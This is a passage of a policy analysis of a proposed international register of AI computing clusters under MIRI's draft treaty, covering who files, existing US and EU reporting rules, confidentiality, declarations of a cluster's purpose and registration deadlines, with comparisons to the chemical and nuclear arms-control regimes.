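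Some places have no treaty party to file for them. Taiwan, for example, might be unable to join because of its disputed status. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts inspections under a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Taiwanese operators could file with their own authorities under a similar arrangement.

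Both versions of the draft also require states to notify the international body before they move chips. The website version requires that the ISIA have the chance to watch the move. The report version requires the Coalition Technical Body to approve the move first, so this part of the register works as a licence.

### When owner, operator and customer differ

Suppose a property company owns a building, a cloud company owns and runs the chips inside, and an AI developer rents all of them for two years. If all three companies file, the register may count the same chips three times, but if each assumes that another has filed, the chips will not appear in it.

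The cluster's operator is the best choice to file the registration. It has the serial numbers and network plans, controls who enters the data hall, and knows when a rack leaves. The chips' owner may be a leasing firm that has never seen them. A customer sees only what the cloud company's software shows, and may not know the building's address.

The owner should still be answerable if the operator fails to file. Otherwise the owner could hand the cluster to a shell company with nothing to lose. Customers would only have to give the operator their real identity and that of their ultimate parent company. Anyone who rents a large block of compute and resells it should have to collect the same details from their own customers, because the operator can identify only its direct customers.

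At New Carlisle, for example, Amazon would file and name Anthropic as the main customer. The research centre that runs Germany's JUPITER supercomputer would file for it. JUPITER's users are mostly separate research projects, and few, if any, would be large enough to name.

Shared data halls need a different rule, because under MIRI's definition all the tenants' chips can count as one cluster, which no single tenant operates. The landlord should file a short entry listing the tenants, and each tenant should supply the details of its own chips.

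### What national rules already collect

An international register would cost less if governments already had the data. Three American measures and one European database cover parts of it.

In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, proposed a rule to carry out Executive Order 14110, which called for reports of the location and total computing power of each large cluster. Under the proposal, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024), companies would have emailed the bureau each quarter about any large cluster they were acquiring or developing, or planned to within six months, and about large training runs. The bureau would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer.

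Those questions would have been a poor basis for a register. The topics in the rule are all about models, such as the security of their weights and the results of safety tests, rather than chips, networks or power. The list was open-ended, so the bureau could have asked about hardware, but the rule did not require it to. A register also needs to list every existing cluster, but the duty to notify depended on an event, so a company that already had a large cluster and left it alone might have had nothing to report. The rule covered American companies and their foreign branches, but apparently not their subsidiaries incorporated abroad.

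The bureau estimated the burden at 5,000 hours a year for all companies together, and thought that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds. If there were 15, each would spend about 333 hours, or two months of one employee's time, which is trivial for a firm that can afford such a cluster. The estimate is little help in predicting the burden under MIRI's threshold, which would cover thousands of small clusters whose operators may have no compliance staff.

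The proposal got no further. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed it as unfinished in November 2024, and President Trump revoked the underlying order two months later. The bureau had already carried out a mandatory survey in January 2024, but only of companies that were developing large models or planned to. Even that data would be hard to pass to an international regulator. Doing so would presumably count as disclosure, which the law behind the survey, the Defense Production Act, forbids unless the president finds that withholding the information is contrary to the national defence.

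Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced S. 5616, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, in the U.S. Senate in December 2024. It would have required anyone who owned a "covered data center", with a size threshold copied from the executive order, to report it to a new office in the Commerce Department. The report would have had to include only the facility's location and its owner's name, so it would not have distinguished Colossus 2 from a site with a fifteenth of its capacity.

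The bill went further on customers and would have required chip sellers and cloud companies to collect each foreign customer's name, its internet address where applicable, the place where it would use the product and information about its ultimate owners. Companies would have reported to the office on how well they followed the standards, but they would have had no general duty to hand over the customer records. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025, so there is no record of compliance.

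**The EU's data-centre database** is the only one of the four that works as a regular register of sites. The European Commission set it up under the 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive to measure energy and water use. It covers data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment, enough for about 700 H100s counting only the chips. The first reports were due in September 2024, and later ones are due each May. They include the site's location, installed power and energy use, as well as its owner and operator, which MIRI's entry lacks. Operators report to the European database directly or through a national scheme where their country has one, so both filing routes are already in use.

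The database does not record AI chips, so an AI cluster may look much like a bank's data centre that uses the same amount of power. It also exempts sites that serve only defence or civil protection, and an arms-control register could hardly do the same. Many eligible sites did not report in the first round. This is discouraging for an international register, because operators only had to report ordinary energy data to their own authorities.

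**The remote-access rule of November 2026.** American export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent them in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is meant to close that gap. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know a data centre will use the chips to provide significant compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also applies if only the ultimate parent company is based there. "Significant" means more than 12 million points of total processing performance, which is about 760 H100s, at one data centre or across several linked ones.

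This rule covers the identity of customers, the hardest field in the register. Data centres and chip exporters must investigate who owns and controls their customers, up to the ultimate parent company, which makes it harder to hide behind a subsidiary. But companies keep most of the results in their own files, and the government sees them mainly when someone applies for a licence. A data centre with no customers from the listed countries may never have to report its total capacity. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops, though the same chips might be able to train other models.

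A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Firms with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports, and those reports could give the bureau a partial record of American-owned clusters in those countries. The rule took effect only on 19 November 2026, so it is too early to know how well companies comply. China is unlikely to accept a register built on data that the United States collects to keep chips from Chinese companies.

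The new rule also formally cancelled the broader AI Diffusion Rule. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that this earlier rule, issued in January 2025, capped chip exports to most countries. Providers could get more chips if they met security standards and accepted strict reporting rules. Their reports might have given Washington a fairly detailed list of foreign clusters, but the bureau never enforced the rule.

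| Measure | Who reports | What the government learns | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce proposal, 2024 | Companies acquiring or developing a large cluster | That the cluster exists or is planned, with more on request | Never finalised |
| S. 5616, 2024 | Owner | Location and owner's name | Lapsed |
| EU database | Data-centre operator | Owner, operator, location, power and energy use | In force |
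| Remote-access rule, 2026 | Mainly exporters | Customers' headquarters and ownership, in some cases | In force |

None of the four requires operators to list their AI chips by type and number, so this information, the core of MIRI's entry, would have to come from new filings. The EU database could at least provide a first list of addresses to write to.

### Trade secrets and target lists

Companies have good commercial reasons to object to a detailed entry. The number of chips, how they are linked and how much power is available would help a rival estimate how large a developer's next model could be and when it might be ready. The customer field would expose contracts that the parties often keep secret. The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged in its 2024 proposal that the information was "extremely sensitive", and asked the public how to collect and store it.

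Governments worry that a list of the world's most valuable computing sites, with coordinates and capacities, would help anyone planning to bomb, sabotage or rob them. MIRI's draft treaty gives governments grounds for concern. The notes on Article V on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website list an advantage of gathering chips in declared facilities, which is that the chips would be easier to destroy if a state kept breaking the treaty. The report by Scher and colleagues uses "disable" instead of "destroy".

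For the largest sites, the register would add little to what an attacker could already find out. Both versions of the notes assume that intelligence agencies probably know where the large data centres are, and Epoch AI publishes a database of many of them. The extra danger is that an attacker could learn details such as which hall holds the chips and where the power enters, or find smaller or military clusters that outsiders haven't noticed.

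START I shows that rivals can exchange this kind of information even about nuclear weapons. But that exchange was secret and between two governments, which already watched each other by satellite. A cluster register might serve more than a hundred governments and would hold private companies' secrets, so a leak would be more likely and harder to trace.

The usual answer is to show different readers different parts of the entry. The public could see national totals. Treaty parties could see each site's location, operator and approximate capacity, which is enough to compare with their own intelligence. Only a small group of inspectors would see serial numbers, network plans and customers' names.

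National totals do not always hide individual sites. If a country has one large cluster, its total is that cluster's capacity, so to hide it the regulator would have to combine small countries into regional figures. Totals are also no use to a government that suspects its neighbour of leaving out a site. The EU publishes only aggregated figures from its database and keeps the data on individual sites confidential. That works for energy statistics, but parties to an AI treaty would need to see the data on each site.

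An operator could keep its chips' serial numbers private until an inspection and give the regulator only a digital fingerprint of the list, calculated with a secret random number so that nobody could guess the contents. At the inspection, the operator would hand over the list and the random number, and the inspectors could confirm that nobody had changed the list since the filing. Until then, the regulator could not compare the numbers with sales records or notice that two sites had declared the same chip, so this method suits sensitive government clusters better than ordinary commercial ones.

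Secrecy is easy to require of the regulator's staff, but staff rules do not bind a government that has received the data. The IAEA's statute already forbids its staff to disclose industrial secrets, and MIRI's website draft requires the ISIA to protect commercial and state secrets. The two versions of MIRI's draft differ on whether governments would receive information about declared training runs. In the website draft, the ISIA would keep this information to itself unless it found a violation. In the other version, the Coalition Technical Body would share it with the United States and China so that each could check compliance. If the register shared data in this second way, the two countries might trust each other's filings more, but everyone else would be giving their data to the two leading competitors.

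The hardest problem may be that governments could use the data for purposes outside the treaty. If an operator in China declares 5,000 smuggled H100s with their serial numbers, and American officials can read the entry, the operator has given them evidence of an export-control violation. The operator would be safer not registering, and the register would then miss some of the chips that other countries most want to find. A rule against using register data in export-control cases would remove much of the operator's risk, but the United States would have to ignore evidence that its own controls had failed.

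## Declaring what a cluster is for

The hardware fields in MIRI's register would show where a cluster is and how its chips connect, but not what the chips are doing. AI chips perform fast, simple arithmetic that software can use to train a model, answer customers' questions or simulate the weather. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the power draw of a single NVIDIA H200 chip during training, inference and twenty-five kinds of work unrelated to AI.

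An operator can change a cluster's use without any building work by stopping one program and starting another, which takes a few hours at most if the data is already on site. At half its peak 16-bit speed, a cluster of 20,000 H100s performs about 10¹⁹ operations a second. It would finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the most that MIRI's draft allows, in about 28 hours. If the register recorded purposes only in its quarterly updates, an operator could complete more than seventy such runs between updates.

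### What MIRI's draft asks about use

The register in both versions of MIRI's draft has no field for a cluster's purpose. The regulator gets information about use through two other articles, one on training and one on monitoring.

*Article IV* of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies requires a state to report any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP to the ISIA before it starts. The report must include all the training code and an estimate of the total FLOP. The state must also give ISIA staff supervised access to the data, with a record of who looked at what and safeguards against copying. The ISIA can refuse the run if this access is inadequate, but the run counts as approved if the ISIA doesn't respond within 30 days. During training, the ISIA can ask for copies of the model and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities.

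Scher and colleagues propose a stricter version. The report itself includes all the training data, and inspectors from both the United States and China must approve the run in writing at the site. They must also check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list.

Article VII deals with everything else that happens on a cluster. In both versions, the operator's declarations of "workloads and operations" are only one method the regulator may use, so the regulator could rely on cameras and power meters and never ask for a declaration. The article also leaves open how detailed a declaration must be and how often the operator must make one.

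So a cluster that only serves customers or simulates the weather might never have to declare its purpose. This fits MIRI's aim of stopping dangerous training. The commentary in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Article VII* accepts that there are legitimate reasons to keep running existing services such as ChatGPT, but concedes that dangerous inference, such as using a model to do research towards superintelligence, is much harder to rule out than training. MIRI was not very worried about this in August 2025, because the models of the time did not seem capable enough to contribute much. That judgement is now out of date, since AI does a growing share of the leading labs' research. A register written today would need to separate inference for customers from inference for the operator's own AI research.

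Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, which accompany an essay by Anthony Aguirre, would have the custodians of AI hardware report the total computation it performs rather than its purpose. Clusters of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, or about a thousand H100s, would also need regular permission from a remote controller to keep working. The total would not reveal what a cluster was used for, because running a busy chatbot and training a new frontier model could take the same amount of computation.

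### A category, a notice or a log

Operators could declare what a cluster is for in three main ways: by choosing a category for the whole cluster, filing a notice before each large run, or providing a continuing log of every job.

A category adds one field to the register entry. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) sorts the work of AI data centres into training, inference and batch analytics, meaning large data-processing jobs that can wait. A register would need to add scientific computing and a "mixed" category for clusters that do several of these kinds of work.

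Declaring a cluster's category of use takes almost no effort and reveals few secrets. It also gives inspectors something to compare with the hardware. Batch analytics, for example, can run almost anywhere and at any time, so inspectors would have reason to question an operator that declares it but has paid for the fast links that training needs.

A category describes a whole cluster with one word, and most large operators would probably choose "mixed", which is accurate but gives the regulator little information. Ansari also expects the distinction between training and inference to become less reliable as developers make models more capable by letting them compute for longer on each question, and as fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) becomes more powerful.

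Reinforcement learning already combines inference and training. The model produces answers, which is inference, and the developer uses scores for those answers to adjust the model's weights, which is training. MIRI's definition of a training run includes reinforcement learning but does not specify whether the operations used to produce the answers count towards the run's total.

**A run notice** covers one job, so it can be much more specific. It might give the start date, the number of chips, the estimated FLOP, the model the developer is starting from and the intended use of the result. MIRI's version, which includes code and data, reveals nearly everything a developer would want to hide from a rival. A notice without them would still reveal the timing and scale of the next model, which is sensitive. Either version gives inspectors specific claims to check, but accurate notices cannot prove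 that the operator has reported every run.

A log records every job as it happens, including how many chips it used and for how long, which customer it was for, and whether it changed a model's weights. Cloud companies already have some of this information. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) points out that they could roughly classify workloads using the data they collect for billing. They could also ask customers to declare the purpose of the hardware they rent, and investigate when the declaration and the data do not clearly match.

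*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes checking that declared uses follow the rules from checking that there are no undeclared uses. Run notices help with the first task. To rule out undeclared uses at a known site, the regulator has to account for all of the cluster's capacity, and only a log is meant to do that.

The accounting would have to be very exact, because a log could match the electricity meter to within 1% and still omit a forbidden run. At half speed, a cluster of 20,000 H100s performs about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations in a month. One per cent of that is 2.6 × 10²³, more than twice the 10²³ FLOP at which MIRI's draft would forbid fine-tuning.

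| Form | What it reveals | Cost to the operator | What it can prove, if checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category | The general kind of work | Minutes per filing | That the hardware suits the declared use |
| Run notice | A developer's plans for one model | Staff time, and delay if approval is needed | That a particular run was the one declared |
| Log | Customers, demand and all internal projects | Permanent record-keeping on every machine | That known chips had no time for other large jobs |

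In its summary, MIRI considers logs strong evidence that no illegal training took place when inspectors re-run a fraction of the logged jobs, but notes that the logs' contents may be secret. An operator could reduce that problem by keeping the log on site and sending the regulator only monthly totals and a digital fingerprint of the log.

A sensible register would require operators to declare a category of use for every cluster, give notice of training runs above a compute threshold, and keep continuous logs only at large sites. A laboratory with 24 H100s could hardly afford the staff for continuous logging, and would take years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

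### How chemical plants declare their purposes

The closest precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1997 and has 193 parties. Its drafters had a similar problem. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention, explains in *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* that toxic chemicals have many peaceful uses and that someone could repurpose an existing chemical facility to make weapons. For instance, dimethyl methylphosphonate is a flame retardant that can also be used to make the nerve agent sarin.

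The convention deals with this through the general purpose criterion. In the treaty text published by the Alva Myrdal Centre, toxic chemicals and their ingredients are chemical weapons unless their owner intends them for a permitted purpose and their "types and quantities" are consistent with that purpose. The rule also covers chemicals invented after governments signed the treaty, because it is based on purpose rather than a list of substances.

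NACWC's *Provisions of the Convention Which Shall Have the Force of Law*, the text as enacted in India, lists the permitted purposes: peaceful activities such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against toxic chemicals; military uses that do not depend on poisoning people; and law enforcement, including riot control.

*Fundamental Provisions*, a guide by NACWC, India's national authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, explains that the test of types and quantities protects against abuse of the test of intent. A company with a few kilograms of a nerve-agent ingredient can plausibly claim to be doing research. If it has 50 tonnes and no product that contains the chemical, its stated intention is not very credible.

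Declarations give inspectors the facts they need to apply this test. The *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, from the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, contains the rules for Schedule 2 chemicals, which include weapon ingredients that also have some commercial uses. Each plant above a certain output must declare its main activities, its capacity, and whether it is "dedicated" to the chemical or "multi-purpose". After each year, it declares how much of the chemical it made, processed or used. Before the next year, it declares how much it expects to make, process or use, and when.

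The plant must also give the purpose, choosing from use on site, sale within the country, direct export and "other". Each option requires a further detail, such as the type of product or the destination country. On the British form, described in the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance notes* (2025), companies choose product types from a list of codes, so they cannot just write "industrial use".

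A plant may make chemicals from different schedules on the same equipment at different times. According to OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022), its government must declare it under the rules for each schedule, not under a general category for flexible plants. The equivalent for computing would be to replace "mixed" with separate declarations for training, inference and scientific work, each with an expected amount of compute.

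The chemical rules also offer a precedent for reinforcement learning. Some production processes make a chemical and soon use it up. The OPCW's member states agreed that a plant must still count such a chemical as production if it is stable. By the same logic, a register could count the answers a model generates during reinforcement learning as part of the training run.

On request, other governments can get a site's location, its main activities and the names of its chemicals, but the annex does not require the OPCW to send them amounts or purposes. An AI register could treat purpose declarations the same way, at least for commercial clusters.

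### Where the chemical analogy fails

The most important difference is that the convention forbids a purpose, while MIRI fears an outcome the developer may not intend. A company that makes flame retardants will not stockpile sarin shells by accident, but MIRI thinks a developer who sincerely wants to build a helpful assistant could end up with a dangerous system, so an honest statement of purpose offers little reassurance.

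MIRI's draft therefore makes the developer's intentions almost irrelevant. Under Article II in both versions, anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is assumed to be trying to create superintelligence. The draft has no list of permitted purposes, but one clause allows exceptions for activities such as safety tests, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. In the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* version, an exception needs a two-thirds vote of the executive council. An exception could allow a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, so developers would have a strong reason to describe a general model as a medical one.

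The test of quantities is also weaker for compute. Serving a popular chatbot can take as many chips as training a frontier model, so a huge cluster may have a harmless purpose. The test of types works better. Weather models usually need more precise numbers than AI does, so a weather centre that spends most of its time on 8-bit arithmetic is probably doing something else. For this reason, both versions of Article VII would let the regulator restrict the precision of a cluster's arithmetic.

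Chemical plants also change more slowly than clusters. The convention requires at least five days' notice before an additional activity begins, which is reasonable for a plant that has to order materials and clean its equipment. A large cluster could finish a forbidden training run and return to serving customers in the same five days. Inspectors can also take samples at a chemical plant to look for undeclared substances, but a finished computation leaves little except records and model weights, which the operator can delete.

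The OPCW's handbook lists missing or late declarations of additional activities among the common problems with Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 plants. AI operators change their plans far more often than the operators of these plants do, so a register that required a new filing for every change would soon be out of date.

### An inference cluster that starts to fine-tune

Suppose a company has registered a cluster of 20,000 H100-equivalents for inference. The company runs an open model with 70 billion weights on it and now wants to fine-tune the model. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word), so the amount of training text determines which of MIRI's rules apply.

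| Text for fine-tuning | Compute | Time on the whole cluster at half speed | Under MIRI's website draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 million tokens | 2.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 21 seconds | No run report |
| 50 billion tokens | 2.1 × 10²² FLOP | 35 minutes | Run report before the start |
| 300 billion tokens | 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP | 3.5 hours | Forbidden without an exception |

The smallest fine-tuning job might train a model on a company's product manuals. It needs no run report, but if the operator has told the ISIA under Article VII that the cluster only does inference, the operator should amend that declaration before the job starts. A register could avoid many trivial amendments by defining "inference" to include a small amount of fine-tuning. The allowance should be a fixed number of operations rather than a percentage of the cluster's compute, because even 1% of a large cluster's monthly compute would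 be far too much.

For the job with 50 billion tokens, the operator would have to add training to the cluster's declared purposes, with an expected amount of compute, and the state would have to send a run report with the code, the estimated FLOP and access to the data. The hardware fields would stay the same unless the operator installed faster links. If the ISIA had limited the bandwidth because the cluster was only for inference, the operator would also need that limit lifted.

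The British chemical rules list changes that require a new declaration, including a change of purpose, a significant increase in planned output and any increase that makes a plant large enough for international inspection. Changing the site's name does not require one. Companies must tell the national authority ten days before the activity begins, which leaves the authority five days to meet the convention's deadline. For a cluster, the equivalent changes would be a new kind of work, a much larger run than planned and a run that crosses a training threshold.

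Planning to fine-tune, buying data and writing code should not be breaches. Article IV requires the state to report a run before "initiation", so a planned run of 2.1 × 10²² FLOP becomes a breach when the operator starts it without a report, even if somebody stops it after a minute. If the operator plans to use only 8 × 10²¹ FLOP but the job runs longer than expected, the breach occurs when the total passes 10²². The duty falls on the state, so the state is in breach even if the operator acted alone. A state that finds a run above the thresholds must report and halt it.

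Changes during an approved run are easier to handle. The ISIA would agree in advance on a set of small modifications that the operator could make without new approval, as long as it reported them to the ISIA. Correcting a software error would presumably qualify, but increasing the training text from 50 billion tokens to 300 billion would not.

Article IV of the draft has no rule for adding up repeated fine-tuning of the same model. An operator could run twelve jobs of 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, each too small to report, and together they would exceed the limit of 10²³. Aguirre's appendices avoid this problem by counting a fine-tuned model's compute as the original training plus everything done since. But if the original training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the point at which he would require registration, even 21 seconds of fine-tuning could trigger a new filing. A better rule might add up all the fine-tuning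 one operator does on one model over a year.

### Can a declaration be too vague to be false?

Sceptics of purpose declarations argue that operators will write something like "AI research and services", which covers almost anything they might do. Nobody could prove such a declaration false, so it would add paperwork without giving the regulator any evidence. The objection is fair when operators declare only a category, especially "mixed".

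The regulator can write the questions so that vague answers are incomplete. British companies that expect no Schedule 2 activity above the threshold have to "state categorically" that they do not intend any. A cluster operator could similarly have to declare that no job will change a model's weights using more than 10²² FLOP before a given date. The operator's own engineers would know whether that statement is true. When a chemical declaration is too unclear for the OPCW to tell whether it can inspect a plant, the state has 90 days to respond to the OPCW's questions before the OPCW informs its Executive Council.

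Precise statements also make enforcement easier, because a false declaration can be an offence whether or not the activity itself was illegal. In Britain, the Chemical Weapons Act 1996 makes it a crime to knowingly give false or misleading information in these declarations. If a similar law covered clusters, a prosecutor would only have to show that the operator declared inference only, knowing that the cluster was training a model, and not that the model was dangerous or that the operator wanted to build a dangerous one.

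A rule against knowingly false declarations would not cover a cloud company that honestly declares a customer is running a chatbot when the customer is training a model. Customers should therefore sign for the purpose of their own jobs, while the operator signs for facts it controls, such as the number of chips and the hours each customer used them.

A purpose declaration is also a forecast, and an operator who honestly declares inference in January may decide to train in March. The British guidance allows declarations during the year because predicting a year's activity can be extremely difficult for companies. A purpose declaration should therefore be a binding promise to keep to the stated use until the operator files an amendment. Training in March without an amendment would break that promise, whatever the operator had intended in January. Leaving the training out of the log would also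 be a false statement.

Very strict rules could make declarations less informative. If a minor mistake could lead to prosecution, careful lawyers would advise every operator to declare every possible use. The regulator can give operators a reason to declare only the uses they need by attaching duties to each one. The operator of a cluster declared for training would have to keep a full log, while the operator of one declared only for inference could file monthly totals and accept slower links.

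All of this depends on someone being able to detect false declarations. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) notes that many proposals for regulating compute, including MIRI's, rely on being able to tell training from inference. The threat of prosecution is also weakest when the government runs the cluster, because a ministry that declares a weather centre and trains a military model there has little to fear from its own country's prosecutors.

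## Registration deadlines

MIRI's draft treaty would require states to file their first register of clusters within 120 days after it enters into force, and to update it at least every 90 days. Whether these deadlines are short enough depends on the size of the cluster. Sixteen H100s would need years to complete a training run that the draft forbids, but Colossus 2, the largest cluster in Epoch AI's data, could complete one in about half an hour.

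### The time limits in MIRI's draft

The version on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website and the one by Scher and colleagues set the same deadlines for states. They differ mainly in what the international body must do in response.

| Event | Website version | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| First register | Within 120 days of entry into force | Same |
| Updates | At least every 90 days | Same |
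| Planned transfer of AI chips | 14 days' notice, and the ISIA may watch | 14 days' notice, and the Coalition Technical Body must approve |
| Emergency transfer | Notice "as soon as practicable" | Same |
| Training run of 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report before the start; 30 days' silence is approval, unless the ISIA extends the period | Report before the start; American and Chinese inspectors approve in writing, with no time limit |

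Neither version sets a deadline for registering a cluster built later. Covered clusters must always be in declared facilities, but the details of a new cluster could wait for the next quarterly update. The regulator would usually learn about the chips sooner, through the 14-day transfer notice. However, an operator at a declared site could create a new cluster by joining two groups of chips with fast links, which would not require a notice because no chips are transferred. A simpler register, without MIRI's system for tracking chips, would have only the quarterly update.

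### How fast a cluster can reach a threshold

A deadline is short enough if the regulator hears about a cluster, and has time to act, before the cluster can finish a forbidden run. The time a run takes is

T = C / (N × p × u)

where T is the time in seconds, C is the training threshold in FLOP, N is the number of chips and p is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s. The last term, u, is utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. With the H100's 990 trillion FLOP/s and a utilisation of 0.4, each chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 29,200 chip-days. Dividing 29,200 by the number of chips gives the time in days.

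| H100s | Time to 10²² FLOP (report required) | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP (limit for new models) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years |
| 100 | 3 days | 292 days |
| 325 | 22 hours | 90 days |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours |

A cluster of about 325 H100s that starts work just after one quarterly update could reach the limit before the next update is due. At the price MIRI quotes, those chips would cost about $10 million, which many companies could afford.

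In the notes to Article V on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, MIRI itself assumes 8-bit numbers and a utilisation of 0.5, which makes each chip two and a half times as fast. At that speed, sixteen H100s take two years rather than five to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, and about 130 could do it within 90 days. The regulator also needs time to send inspectors and stop a run. If that took 30 days, a run could last 120 days, and about 97 chips would be enough.

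A sensible rule would require any new cluster above 100 H100-equivalents to be registered before it is switched on. Smaller clusters could have a short period afterwards, but 90 days is too long. The draft limits fine-tuning to 10²³ FLOP, which 100 H100s could reach in 12 days on MIRI's assumptions. A deadline of seven days after switch-on would give the regulator a little time before such a cluster could reach the limit, and even a laboratory with 24 chips should be able to complete the form by then.

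Any registration deadline after switch-on is too late for the largest clusters, because an operator with 100,000 H100s could finish a forbidden training run overnight and still register on time the next morning.

### Which event should trigger a filing

If owners must register large clusters before switching them on, some earlier event has to trigger the duty to file. The main candidates are the purchase of the chips, the start of construction, the connection of power and the first use.

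If the deadline runs from the purchase of the chips, the regulator can check the date against the seller's copy of the invoice. But a company may order chips long before it knows where they will go, and may later cancel part of the order. It could also build a cluster without any single purchase above the threshold, by using chips that it leases, already owns or buys eight at a time.

Construction gives the earliest warning of a large site and is often visible by satellite. It is less useful for small clusters, which fit into existing rooms. The decision to build is also hard to date from outside, because a board may approve a project in stages. At that point the owner may not have chosen the chips, so the filing would contain estimates.

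The date of the power connection is easier to establish, because the grid company can confirm it. The connection comes late in the project but normally before the chips can do any work. However, some sites generate their own electricity, and a modest cluster may not need a new connection. A hundred H100s draw 70 kilowatts, not counting cooling and other equipment, and many commercial buildings could already supply that.

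First use is the only one of these events that every working cluster goes through, but often only the operator knows when it happened. The treaty would have to define it carefully, because engineers run test jobs before they hand over a new cluster, and an operator could describe several days of training as a test. First use should therefore mean the first time that enough chips to exceed the registration threshold run any job together, including a test.

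Large clusters should have two filings, because no single deadline trigger works for clusters of every size. The owner of a planned cluster above 10,000 H100-equivalents would send a short notice when it decided to build the cluster or ordered the chips, whichever came first. It would then file the full entry, with serial numbers and network links, before switching the cluster on. The US Commerce Department's 2024 proposal also covered planned clusters.

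Large clusters also grow in stages. The capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has been doubling every seven months, and a site growing at that pace would add about a third to its capacity between quarterly updates. Each new hall should have its own deadline, as a new cluster would. Otherwise an owner could register the first 1,000 chips before switch-on and wait until the end of the quarter to register the next 50,000.

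### How nuclear deadlines moved earlier

The IAEA has separate deadlines for nuclear material and for the buildings that hold it. Under its standard safeguards agreement, a state's first report must list the material it had at the end of the month in which the agreement took effect, and is due within 30 days of that date. A state whose agreement took effect on 5 March would have until 30 April. That is 56 days, less than half of MIRI's 120. The comparison is a little unfair to MIRI, because few governments know who owns 20 H100s, while they tend to know who holds their uranium and plutonium.

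The rule for buildings is a better guide to when new clusters should be registered, because the IAEA first set the deadline too late and then had to change it. The rule is Code 3.1 of the Subsidiary Arrangements, detailed documents that national parliaments do not have to ratify. According to Carnegie Endowment (2009), the 1976 version required states to report a new facility "normally no later than 180 days before" nuclear material was due to arrive. By then a plant could be nearly complete, and the IAEA found that it did not have enough time to plan and prepare its safeguards.

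In the early 1990s the IAEA replaced its old deadline with Modified Code 3.1, which requires a state to give notice as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility or authorises its construction. Applied to a cluster, the old deadline would fall six months before the chips arrive, when moving a wall or a cable route is already expensive. With notice at the planning stage, the regulator could ask for separate power meters or places for cameras. According to Scher and colleagues, the IAEA already publishes guidelines for designing nuclear facilities that are easier to inspect, which also lowers the cost of compliance.

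The new rule led to a long dispute with Iran. In February 2003, shortly after the discovery of its secret enrichment plant at Natanz, Iran accepted modified Code 3.1 through an exchange of letters. Four years later it told the IAEA it was returning to the 1976 version, saying its parliament had never ratified the change. The IAEA replied that a state cannot alter the arrangements on its own.

The difference mattered in 2009, when Iran disclosed a second enrichment plant, under construction near Qom. Iran argued that it was reporting early, because no nuclear material had arrived. Under the modified rule, the report had been overdue since the decision to build. According to an IAEA report circulated by the UN Security Council (2011), the Council sided with the agency in resolution 1929 of 2010, which required Iran to comply fully with its safeguards agreement, including modified Code 3.1.

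Iran agreed to apply the rule again under the 2015 nuclear deal, as South Asian Voices' *Iran's Tryst with the Modified Code 3.1* recounts. But in February 2024 the IAEA reported that Iran had broken ground on a reactor near Darkhovin without giving the required notice, according to FDD's *Iran Failed to Declare New Nuclear Facility, IAEA Reports* (2024).

An AI treaty could avoid part of this argument by stating that its deadlines are binding and that no state can withdraw from them separately. MIRI's draft does this almost too firmly by putting its 120- and 90-day deadlines in the main text of Article V. In the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* version, a single party can block an amendment to the main text. The executive council can change "implementation methods" by a majority, but the draft does not specify whether these include deadlines. MIRI acknowledges that its numbers are guesses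 and that a real treaty might put such details elsewhere. An annex would be a good place, since the conference of all parties could revise it on the council's recommendation, and states would accept that procedure when they joined the treaty.

A more recent Iranian case shows that a filing can be nearly useless. Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, in 2025. By mid-November 2026 it had still not let inspectors visit, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *UN nuclear watchdog raises alarm over uninspected Iran uranium enrichment plant* quotes the IAEA as saying it does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. A cluster register should therefore treat an entry as filed only when the essential fields are complete, so an operator who wrote "northern Norway,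 number of chips to follow" would not have met the deadline.

### Chemical declarations and how many arrive on time

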